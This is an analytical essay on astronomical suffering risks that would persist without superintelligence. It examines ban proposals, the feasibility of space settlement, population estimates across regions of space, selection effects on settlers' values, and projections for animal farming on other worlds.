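# Astronomical suffering risks that remain in futures without superintelligence

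## Suffering risks and what remains after giving up superintelligence

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the research on s-risks concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. A superintelligence could settle other star systems and run enormous numbers of minds there, and if its goals gave no weight to suffering, some of those minds might suffer terribly. This possibility is a reason to want superintelligence never to be built, but the strength of that reason depends on how much risk of astronomical suffering would remain without it.

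Giving up superintelligence would probably not eliminate risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks). In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe several s-risks that don't require superintelligence. Competition might fill an economy with overworked digital minds (minds that run on computers and may be able to feel), and cruel people might use better technology to keep prisoners alive and in pain indefinitely. Anyone who would give up superintelligence to prevent suffering needs to know how much suffering to expect from sources like these.

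### What counts as a suffering risk

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, meaning an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They think such amounts are possible mostly because the number of minds could grow so large. They cite one estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a million of the minds around one such star lived in misery, there would be more than a billion miserable minds for each of the about eight billion people alive today.

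They then distinguish three kinds of bad outcome using a deliberately crude score that assigns +1 to a mostly happy life, 0 to never existing, and −1 to a mostly unhappy life.

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some point in time undergoes hellish suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
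- In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones when one counts everybody who will ever live.

A future can have an astronomical suffering outcome without a net one, or the reverse. A civilisation of 10²⁰ people in which one in a thousand lives in hell has an astronomical outcome but is far from a net one. A future can therefore contain an s-risk even if it goes well for nearly everyone in it. A shrunken humanity of ten thousand, six thousand of them wretched, has a net outcome, but the numbers are far too small for an s-risk. People with different moral views also disagree about which of the three outcomes they could tolerate. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept an astronomical or net outcome if it led to much more happiness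 later, but they would reject a pan-generational net outcome under all circumstances. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would already object to the civilisation of 10²⁰.

Althaus and Gloor measure the size of the suffering differently. Their paper *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway, or at least to the part of it that people can influence. Their example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count this as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

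Sotala and Gloor's absolute yardstick suits a comparison of futures with and without superintelligence better than a relative one, because it does not shift with what one expects of AI. Suppose settlers on other planets one day cause a thousand times all the suffering in Earth's history. By a relative yardstick, someone who expects superintelligence to fill whole galaxies with misery may find that amount insignificant, while someone who expects no superintelligence will find it enormous, even though the victims are the same. A relative yardstick does have an advantage for setting priorities, since almost any misfortune in a big enough future will exceed the historical record, and a label that fits everything is not much use for deciding which risks matter most.

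### By-products, malice and nature

How could that much suffering come about? Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities into three classes according to the mechanism.

*Incidental* s-risks arise when the efficient way to reach a goal causes a lot of suffering, and whoever is pursuing the goal either does not mind or will not accept a less efficient alternative. For instance, animals evolved to learn from pain, so engineers might find that artificial learners also do better with something like pain, and might then run huge numbers of them. *Agential* s-risks come from agents who actively want to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. An example would be a cruel dictator with much better technology than Stalin had. *Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals living on many planets with the hunger, disease and predation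 they face on Earth, though this would be an incidental s-risk if humans had brought them there. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

He offers all of this as informed guesswork. He warns that the examples might cover only a small fraction of s-risks, because people today may be no better able to imagine the rest than medieval scholars were to imagine the atomic bomb.

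Baumann uses factory farming to illustrate how incidental s-risks arise, since the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to make the animals miserable. But he denies that factory farming is an s-risk that has already come true, because to qualify, the suffering would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. If "several" means at least three, farms alone would have to kill a thousand times as many, or 70 trillion a year, to qualify. The actual threshold would be even higher, because current suffering also includes that of people and wild animals, and Baumann takes wild animals to be the vast majority of sentient beings on the planet.

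Sotala and Gloor set the bar higher still, since they compare future suffering with all past suffering on Earth, including suffering from natural causes. Animals have lived here for more than half a billion years. If the planet stays habitable for another billion and life continues much as it has, that would add perhaps twice the suffering that has already occurred, which is not enough to count as "vastly exceeding" it. So one planet carrying on roughly as it does now will not produce an s-risk, however bad it is. An s-risk would require far more sufferers or far more intense suffering, and the obvious sources of such an increase are other worlds and minds that need much less room and food than an animal does.

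None of Baumann's three mechanisms requires superintelligence. Indifference and a profit motive are enough to cause incidental suffering, and people have always caused the agential kind. DiGiovanni likewise traces s-risks to space settlement, new technology and bad values as well as to AI. He considers AI especially important because it can copy labour cheaply, surpass human problem-solving and keep its goals for a very long time. Giving up superintelligence would therefore remove a powerful means of causing suffering on a vast scale, but the motives and some other means would remain.

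### What relinquishment forbids and what it leaves

*Relinquishment* is a lasting and effective decision not to build superintelligence, while other technology continues. A ten-year moratorium is not lasting when the settlement of space could go on for millions of years, and a ban is not effective if only the cautious obey it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped but no one else did, they would likely gain a couple of years.

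Relinquishment would rule out only superintelligence. Companies could still build bigger rockets, biologists could still engineer plants and animals for other climates, and neuroscientists could still work towards brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of an ordinary person would not be a superintelligence, since it would be no cleverer than the person. It is harder to say whether a million emulations of a brilliant person, all running at high speed and working together, would count as one, and whoever drafts the ban would have to decide.

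A great deal of AI below superintelligence would also remain, including general systems. Allowing only narrow AI, such as programs that just drive cars or predict the shapes of proteins, would be a stricter ban, though people sometimes confuse the two. The strongest models of late 2026 are general, and the same model can write software, prove theorems and discuss a patient's symptoms. AI can already do research at the highest level in some fields. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI's solution of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics since 1859. To prevent superintelligence, governments would only have to stop the development of more advanced systems, whereas returning to narrow AI would also mean withdrawing systems that people already use every day. If general AI systems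 can feel, or come to be able to, the risk of mistreating them would remain under a ban on superintelligence but mostly disappear under a rule that allows only narrow AI.

Legislators can easily end up with the stricter ban while using the name of the looser one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they brought to the US Congress in September 2026, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks. That is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans at virtually everything. A court could reasonably find that the best models of 2026 already fit the definition, and a new federal agency would then supervise their destruction. The bill may never become law, however. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,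 reported that it faced long odds.

### Three futures without superintelligence

The world could end up without superintelligence for quite different reasons, and only one of them is a decision.

An *enforced ban* stops people who could otherwise build superintelligence. Everything else they know how to make stays available, and so do the means of enforcement, including inspectors, registers of computer chips, and intelligence services that monitor researchers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, an early OpenAI post, that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. If they are right, a ban would remove one danger with tools that a lasting tyranny could later use. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their draft treaty could be abused by governments in this way. They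 think the alternative is worse because, on the present course, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the most powerful technology in the world.

A *technical limit* would make the inspectors unnecessary if it made superintelligence impossible, or so difficult that nobody ever built it. AI would improve until it reached the limit, and nobody would need to restrict chips or research to prevent superintelligence. Such a world could well contain more AI systems, and more capable ones, than a world with a ban, because a regulator who fears superintelligence will want to stop some way short of it. Little in the events of 2026 suggests that a limit is close, though one could still exist at a higher level of capability. Landymore reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worried in November that AI may be nearing the point where models build more powerful successors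 without human involvement.

Civilization could also *collapse*. After a nuclear war or a pandemic bad enough to wreck the chip industry, nobody would train large models or send settlers into space. The survivors might be miserable for centuries, which could amount to a net suffering outcome, but a few million people on one planet cannot suffer on an astronomical scale. If their descendants recover enough to build spaceships, they will very likely rebuild computers on the way and face the same choice about superintelligence that people face now, possibly in a worse state. In a note to the Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Althaus and Gloor observe that disaster shelters make survival more likely but may also lead to worse futures in expectation, if rebuilding brings worse values and worse arms races than the current trajectory. So a collapse prevents superintelligence permanently only if recovery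 never comes or stops early, or if the rebuilders choose to ban it themselves. If recovery fails, humans have little chance of causing an s-risk.

The *baseline* is the suffering to expect in a future where nobody ever builds superintelligence. It evidently depends on why nobody builds it. The baseline would be low after a permanent collapse, but it could be very high if the reason is a technical limit. Under a ban, it depends largely on what the ban leaves in place.

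### What current proposals would leave in place

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills before them to ban superintelligent AI. Three proposals from outside the legislatures show how much the possible restrictions differ.

The simplest proposal dates from October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement whose early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have since signed the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will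 do it safely and controllably. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would leave nearly everything else unrestricted, including general AI up to roughly human level and brain emulation.

The two conditions for lifting the prohibition concern safety, control and consent, not suffering. A superintelligence firmly controlled by people who care nothing for animals or digital minds could satisfy both. This fits DiGiovanni's more general point that getting AI systems to do what humans intend appears neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

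The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave much less. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another that large.

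The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted computation today will fit under the limit in a little over two years, so a cap on computation alone would not block it for long. The coalition would exempt safe systems built for a particular use, such as self-driving cars. For new AI, the treaty therefore comes fairly close to the narrow-only world. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in monitored facilities, which would presumably let inspectors see any large brain emulation project too. The treaty would not restrict rockets, farms or biotechnology.

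At the other end is a proposal that would keep superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit or who would check compliance. They treat relinquishment only as a fallback, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also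 titled *People must remain in control of the future*, takes the proposal to mean that there are no limits at all. That is harsh on the principle, but it is hard to say what the proposal rules out until somebody names a first limit.

The statement and the treaty are not quite relinquishment either, because both include conditions for ending them. Scher and colleagues expect to need "potentially decades" and then, if all goes well, a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI with due caution. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, are more explicit. They want to delay superintelligence to 2040 and do not believe that people can stave it off, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay may be very valuable, but hardly any of its value would come from avoiding astronomical suffering in the meantime. If superintelligence arrives in 2090 rather than 2035, nearly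 all of the long future still lies ahead, and the benefit of the delay is a better chance of getting superintelligence right.

For someone who wants as little suffering as possible, the value of relinquishment proper is the suffering to expect if somebody builds superintelligence, allowing for any suffering it might prevent, minus the suffering to expect if nobody ever does. If this second amount, the baseline, is close to zero, relinquishment would avoid nearly all the expected suffering. If the baseline is almost as large as the total with superintelligence, giving up superintelligence would achieve very little, and if it is larger, giving it up would make things worse.

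## Settling space without superintelligence

Settling space would remove the limit that a single planet sets on the suffering from farms, tyrannies and wars. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), Gloor writes that without space colonisation there are no s-risks "by action", meaning s-risks caused by human activity. He seems to be right about beings with bodies, but digital minds may be an exception, because even one planet could run a great many of them. The baseline therefore depends heavily on whether people who give up superintelligence could and would still settle space.

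### What settlers would need

In 2014, Nick Beckstead reviewed for the Global Priorities Project whether people could eventually found settlements around other stars that would survive without Earth, given unlimited time and no major catastrophe. He found no book or academic paper arguing that this is impossible, and several arguing that it is possible. Because enthusiasts are more likely to write books on the subject, he also looked for sceptics. The best he found was the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who worried mostly about the cost and how many people it would take.

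Rockets are the most advanced part of the project. SpaceX's Starship, a reusable rocket for carrying people and cargo to the Moon and Mars, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). It released a batch of communications satellites before the company cut the flight short for safety. Starship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars, according to Jones (2026), *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* reports that NASA intends to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and China before 2030. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, hopes to land a Starship on Mars in five or six years, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск раскрыл сроки первых полетов Starship на Луну и Марс* (2026). His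 dates deserve some scepticism, since Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) noted in February that he had kept postponing Mars and was now putting the Moon first. But rockets do not need superintelligence, since engineers landed people on the Moon in 1969 with computers far weaker than a modern phone.

Keeping people alive on the Moon for years is harder. *The race to establish the first Moon base is on* (O'Callaghan, 2026) notes that six crews have landed there and none stayed longer than a few days. The surface can be hotter than 120 °C by day and colder than −130 °C at night, and it is constantly exposed to radiation. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that NASA wants a nuclear power plant and quarters for long stays on the Moon sometime in the 2030s. China plans a permanent settlement by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could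 mark a space-race tipping point* (2026), and both China and the US are heading for the south pole because settlers could turn the ice there into water, air and rocket fuel.

A settlement in Beckstead's sense can't depend on deliveries, so settlers would have to recycle their air and grow their own food. In the best-known attempt on Earth, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona, in 1991. After about sixteen months, the managers had to pump in oxygen. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that a Martian settlement would need at least a century before it could feed a million people. AI could help design better greenhouses, but much of the work is trial and error with crops and human bodies, which would take time even with AI's help. It is also uncertain whether settlers could reproduce. Beckstead reports that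 attempts to breed mice and hatch fish eggs in orbit have gone badly, probably because of weightlessness. Settlers wouldn't need superintelligence to imitate gravity with a rotating habitat or stop radiation with a thick enough layer of material, though both are heavy and expensive.

Industry is the step that depends most on AI. Stross told Beckstead that today's industrial civilisation probably needs at least a billion people, counting teachers, nurses and entertainers as well as engineers. He found it hard to see how a settlement could replace it with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people. Beckstead answers that machines able to do essentially all human tasks could build a civilisation even in a very hostile place. Stross agreed that people would probably settle the stars if they had such machines, but he was less sure that anyone would ever make them.

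Such machines would be roughly as capable as people, so relinquishment would permit them, though the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues probably would not. Even under the treaty, specialised robots could do a lot of the digging and welding. SpaceX already plans to use robots this way. Jim Cantrell, a member of its founding team, told the New York Post that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up" (Zimmerman 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*).

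Even without capable robots, a settlement could grow through births. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population grew in the 1960s, would become a million in 350 years and a billion in 700. For most of that time they would need imports from Earth, which someone would have to keep paying for. Lack of AI would make an independent settlement late and expensive, but not impossible.

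### Travel between stars

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and Voyager 1, the fastest object people have sent out of the Solar System, would take over 70,000 years to cover that distance. The engineer Robert Zubrin told Beckstead that known physics allows ships to reach a few per cent of the speed of light, which would cut the journey to a century or two. Beckstead considers nuclear propulsion the least speculative way to reach that speed.

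Energy is a serious obstacle for a civilisation on one planet. By Stross's estimate, bringing a two-tonne craft to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 10¹⁸ joules, about a day of world energy production, and slowing it down at the other end takes as much again. A ship for several hundred people might weigh 100,000 tonnes, which would raise the total to more than two centuries of world production. A slower ship would need much less, because energy rises with the square of the speed. At 1% of light speed, it would need only a hundredth as much. The Sun emits enough energy for the faster ship in less than a thousandth of a second, so a civilisation that had already spread through the Solar System and collected even a small part of that light could easily power it.

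The journey would take passengers at least several decades. They might raise children to finish it, carry frozen embryos, or find a way to sleep through it. Dust would be a danger, though a smaller one than some critics suppose. The philosopher Ed Regis compared hitting something the size of a grain of salt to meeting a hydrogen bomb, but Beckstead calculates that a one-milligram grain would release about as much energy as 100 kg of TNT at a tenth of light speed, and only 1 kg at a hundredth. Armour could plausibly withstand that. Geoffrey Landis, another of the people Beckstead interviewed, was more concerned that machines would have to work for hundreds or thousands of years, which few can do today. Robots would make nearly everything easier, since they need no air and can tolerate a long trip.

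The most ambitious plans rely entirely on machines. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described in 2013 how a civilisation could dismantle Mercury, build solar collectors from it and use the energy to launch probes at other galaxies. Each probe would make copies of itself from rock it found and send them further. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, takes this as evidence that standard physics permits settlement beyond the Milky Way. The plan assumes that machines can mine, build and repair without help. This is a large engineering assumption, but bacteria already copy themselves without any intelligence, and nothing in the job obviously requires outthinking the best humans. A superintelligence would presumably develop the technology much sooner.

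One of Stross's strongest points was that perhaps nobody would pay for this, since an interstellar settlement could repay its investors only after centuries, if ever. Beckstead replies that people have such varied motives that somebody will probably want to try. That seems highly likely over a very long future, because even after a thousand years without interest, one rich group could decide to try, and its success could lead to many more attempts. There might also be an obstacle that nobody has thought of. Landis noted that people have seen no sign of alien settlers, which is a little odd if settling the stars is possible.

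### The ladder of scale

Earth receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The Sun emits about 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, some two billion times more, and almost all of it escapes into empty space. Settling other planets would capture very little of this light. Mars, for example, receives only about an eighth as much as Earth. To use most of the Sun's light, settlers would have to build habitats and collectors in open space. Newberry thinks they would have good reasons to, since building there takes less energy than building on a planet's surface, deep in its gravity well.

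Newberry estimates how many lives the future could hold if people settled and filled each of four regions. For comparison, about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

| Settled region | Lives in biological bodies | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The biological figure for Earth assumes 11 billion lives a century for a million years. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplies the 11 billion by two billion, the ratio of available sunlight, to get about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century, and assumes this rate lasts an average of 2.5 billion years. For the digital figures, Newberry assumes that 1% of the available sunlight powers digital minds that each use about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain.

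Each row is conditional on people getting that far and filling the region quickly compared with the billions of years they then spend there, so none is a forecast. If the chance of settling the Solar System is one in a million, the expected number of biological lives there is a millionth of the figure in its row. That is still 10²¹, or ten billion times as many as there have been so far.

Newberry also seems to have made an arithmetic error. He says that the Milky Way's capacity is the Solar System's multiplied by the number of stars, which is at least 10¹¹. That gives about 10³⁰ biological lives a century, but he writes 10²⁵ and carries the lower number into the row for the reachable universe. By his own method, both biological figures should be about 100,000 times higher. With that correction, a region of any size in the table can hold very roughly ten thousand times as many digital minds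 as people, whereas the uncorrected table puts the ratio at a billion beyond the Solar System. There is a similar problem in his example of an extremely conservative reader, who gives the Solar System a chance of 1 in 10,000 and everything beyond it no chance. Newberry reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this reader, but his own point estimates give about 10²³, which is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

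The table counts lives without regard to how good or bad they are, and it leaves out animals. But it shows that an s-risk would require only a small part of the expansion it covers, and nobody would need to leave the Solar System. If settlers captured a millionth of the Sun's light, they would have over 2,000 times what reaches Earth. If that light sustained as much animal suffering per watt as sunlight on Earth has, the total would match the suffering of half a billion years of animal life on Earth in about 230,000 years, and the Sun will last another five billion. Bases on the Moon and a few cities on Mars would fall far short of that total.

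Gloor's rule that there are no s-risks by action without space settlement might fail for digital minds, depending on what they could feel. If Earth alone could hold 10¹⁸ digital lives, that would be ten million times the number of humans who have lived so far.

### Prevention or delay

Giving up superintelligence would remove the fastest way into space, but the discussion above suggests that slower ways would remain. Gloor's map of possible futures also includes some in which humans, or a biological species descended from them, settle space without any AI smarter than people.

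He also thinks that even terrible disasters would seldom stop settlement permanently. After talking to researchers who had studied recovery from collapse, he estimated that large catastrophes from biological or nuclear weapons would only delay it in about 80 to 93% of cases. He admits that he had not thought about the number in much detail, so it is best treated as an informed impression. The estimate is also for a single catastrophe. If each one had a 7 to 20% chance of ending the prospect of settlement, the chance of that prospect surviving five would be between a third and 70%. Gloor considers a long series unlikely, because a civilisation would probably escape the cycle at some point, perhaps by settling space.

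Delay itself makes little difference at this scale. If people could fill the Solar System for the next five billion years, starting a thousand years late would lose 0.00002% of that time, and starting a million years late would lose 0.02%. Distant galaxies are a little more complicated because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of them out of reach, but Gloor concludes that delays are largely negligible there too unless they last for millions of years. How the settlers behave once they arrive matters much more. So if relinquishment postponed settlement by a few centuries, the postponement alone would reduce expected suffering by almost nothing.

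A better argument on the other side is that humanity might die out during a long delay, before settling space. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, explains how fast such risks add up. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. He uses this to argue that others have overestimated the value of reducing extinction risk. He does not discuss giving up superintelligence, but the formula applies here too. Suppose it takes a thousand years to found settlements that could outlive Earth. Thorstad considers two levels of risk, 20% and 1% a century. Humanity would have an 11% chance of lasting that long at the higher risk and a 90% chance at the lower. If settlement took ten thousand years, the chance would be practically zero at the higher risk and 37% at the lower.

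Natural disasters would barely matter, since Newberry cites evidence that they have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year, or about 1% over a thousand years. Human inventions are much more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, close to Thorstad's higher level of risk, but attributed more than half of it to AI. If relinquishment removed all of the AI risk, about 7% a century would remain, and if the risk stayed constant, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The risk could instead fall as people learned to defend themselves against engineered diseases, or rise as they invented worse ones. Ord's figure also includes some catastrophes that would leave survivors.

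This lowers the baseline, but not by much compared with the ladder. Halving the chance of settling the Solar System halves the expected suffering from it, and even the 11% figure cuts it only about ninefold, whereas the step from Earth to the Solar System multiplies the available energy by two billion. The baseline would become small in this way only if humanity were nearly certain to die out before it could leave Earth, which hardly anyone would call a success. Gloor says that people who want above all to reduce suffering should not increase the risk of extinction, and should look for ways to improve the future that others can support.

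Enforcing relinquishment could also prevent settlement more directly. Inspectors could visit a Martian data centre, though the trip might take most of a year. They could do little about a settlement at Proxima Centauri, because a warning from Earth would take 4.2 years to arrive and a ship might take a century. A government committed to permanent relinquishment might therefore forbid settlements that could make their own chips, or any settlement outside the Solar System. Otherwise, one of those settlements might eventually build a superintelligence. Alternatively, every ship could carry institutions or machines that enforce the ban on superintelligence and that nobody aboard can change, but this would require a very durable form of control.

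Banning interstellar travel would not rule out an s-risk, because the Solar System alone is large enough for one. But it would cap the baseline many orders of magnitude lower. With Newberry's error corrected, the Milky Way could hold about 10¹⁴ times as many biological lives as the Solar System. The design of the ban might therefore affect the baseline more than any delay would.

### Does expansion favour people who ignore suffering?

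The people who settle space might not share the values of people in general. According to an argument called the *Upside-focused Colonist Curse*, expansion tends to select for those who care little about suffering. In a simple example, two groups that value happiness compete for the same stars, but only one also cares about preventing suffering. That group must spend time and resources identifying and avoiding ways of expanding that would cause suffering, while the other takes the fastest route. The faster group reaches more stars, uses those to reach still more, and eventually owns nearly all of them.

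The careful group could prevent some kinds of suffering by expanding as fast as possible now and being kind later. But if the fastest method of expansion uses vast numbers of digital workers that suffer, much of the harm will have happened before the group feels ready to be kind. The group would also have to think about wars with rivals before meeting them. And its values might change during the expansion, so that later generations never carried out the plan to be kind.

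The argument is valid, but its conclusion holds only if caution puts settlers at a large disadvantage, values pass reliably from one settlement to the next, and there are enough rounds of settlement for small differences to add up. Slow settlement by humans probably would not meet these conditions.

Human settlers are limited by propulsion, money and the time it takes to build up an industry, and caring about suffering makes none of these much worse. It could even help a little, since settlers who refuse to keep farm animals don't have to feed them. It would be a serious handicap mainly if cheap labour came from digital minds that could suffer. Settlers who refused to use such minds, or insisted on treating them well, might then fall far behind.

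The assumption that settlements inherit their founders' values is even weaker. Suppose a typical step to a new star takes a thousand years, including the voyage and the time until the new settlement can launch its own ships. Very few societies today have the values their ancestors had a thousand years ago. The Puritans who founded Massachusetts in the 1630s went there because of their faith and tried hard to keep out people who did not share it, yet Massachusetts is now one of the least religious US states. A settlement of careless people could have compassionate descendants, and the reverse could happen just as easily. Selection has little effect on a trait that changes faster than it spreads.

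The number of rounds of settlement depends on how far people go. Settling the Solar System would take few rounds, and radio messages cross it in hours, so settlements could still trade, argue and make laws together. Crossing the Milky Way in steps of ten light years would take about ten thousand rounds. A slight advantage could become decisive over that many rounds if something preserved the values behind it for ten million years.

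One kind of selection would begin with the first ship, without a race or many generations of settlement. People who worry a lot about suffering are often uneasy about settling space, so they are less likely to fund a settlement or volunteer for one. The founders would then care somewhat less about suffering than the people they left behind. This bias could matter most when the founders write the rules for how a new settlement treats animals or digital workers. It would probably be mild, because a settlement of hundreds of thousands of people could not be filled only with enthusiasts.

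The argument applies much better to machines than to humans. A self-replicating probe could use error correction to copy its goals exactly, so later copies would not depart from them as children can depart from their parents' values. The probe would not need to be superintelligent, so relinquishing superintelligence would not rule it out. If people who gave up superintelligence left the settling to such robots, anything the first builders failed to care about could still be missing from the robots' goals ten thousand steps later.

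## Animal farming on other worlds

If settlers take farm animals with them, each new settlement adds to the number of farmed animals. The animals' suffering would be incidental in Baumann's sense, a by-product of cheap food, since a farmer who gives each animal more room has higher costs than a competitor who doesn't. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025) describes the conditions this competition has produced on Earth. Most chickens raised for meat live in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each, and many go lame because breeders have selected them for fast growth. Breeding sows often live in stalls too narrow to turn around in.

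Technology helped bring this about. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors sometimes, because birds without sunlight run short of vitamin D. After chemists learned to make the vitamin, farmers could add it to the feed and keep the birds inside for life, and antibiotics let them keep more birds in each shed. None of these changes required AI. On the Moon or in a rotating habitat, every farm would be indoors from the start.

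### Farmed animals today and in 2033

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated how many animals people farm, covering the most numerous kinds, and has forecast the numbers for 2033. The table gives its figures in billions, with 90% intervals in brackets. The chicken data had no intervals.

| Animals | Slaughtered per year, recent | Slaughtered in 2033 | Alive at any time, recent | Alive at any time, 2033 |
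|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 76.2 | 87.3 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Fish | 133.6 (86.0–181.2) | 155.1 (99.8–210.4) | 222.6 (180.1–265.2) | 258.6 (209.1–308.0) |
| Shrimp | 440 (300–620) | 762.7 (520.1–1,100) | 230 (150–370) | 398.7 (260–641.4) |
| Insects | 472.2 (51.4–2,600) | 4,900 (1,800–17,300) | 38.2 (3.7–254.7) | 417 (111.8–1,700) |

The recent figures come from different years, so their sum is not a total for any single year. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 1.6 trillion animals were slaughtered in 2023 and that almost 6 trillion will be in 2033, about 95% of them invertebrates. Chickens make up nearly all farmed land animals. Browning and Veit put the rest at roughly 1.5 billion pigs, a billion sheep and goats, and 300 million cows a year.

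Nearly all the growth comes from insects, which are also the least certain part. Investors have put over $2 billion into insect farming since 2014. If most of the companies fail and the others sell expensive products to a few customers, the number of insects farmed will be near the bottom of the interval. The count covers only black soldier flies and mealworms, leaving out silkworms, honeybees and crickets. Much of the investment is in feed for pets, fish, pigs and chickens, so cheap insects could also help other kinds of farms expand.

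### Plans to take animals into space

Designs for space settlements have often included farm animals. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed large space colonies that would feed 143 people per hectare, with much of the protein coming from poultry and pork. Three years later Thomas Heppenheimer described how such colonies could raise fish, rabbits, sheep and laying hens. More recent plans favour smaller animals. The geologist Kevin Cannon, who has studied how to feed a million people on Mars, would rely on insects and on food grown from cells.

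Lunar Hatch, a project at the French ocean research institute Ifremer, aims to farm sea bass on the Moon. Willsher (2025), in *Sea bass in space*, explains that the researchers want to fill the first tanks with water from lunar ice. Shrimp and worms would feed on the fish's droppings, and the fish would eat the shrimp and worms. The team has shaken fertilised eggs as hard as a Soyuz rocket would, and the eggs still developed normally. According to Ifremer's *Fish on the menu at the future moon base?*, the eggs also coped well with weightlessness in tests. By spring 2025 the team had done all the simulations it could on the ground and was waiting for a place on a space mission, with no launch date.

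About 200 sea bass would give seven astronauts two portions a week for 16 weeks. At that rate, each person would need 93 fish a year, and a city of a million would need 93 million. Farms today slaughter about 26 chickens and fish a year for each person on Earth, so a settlement that ate this way would kill more than three times as many vertebrates per person.

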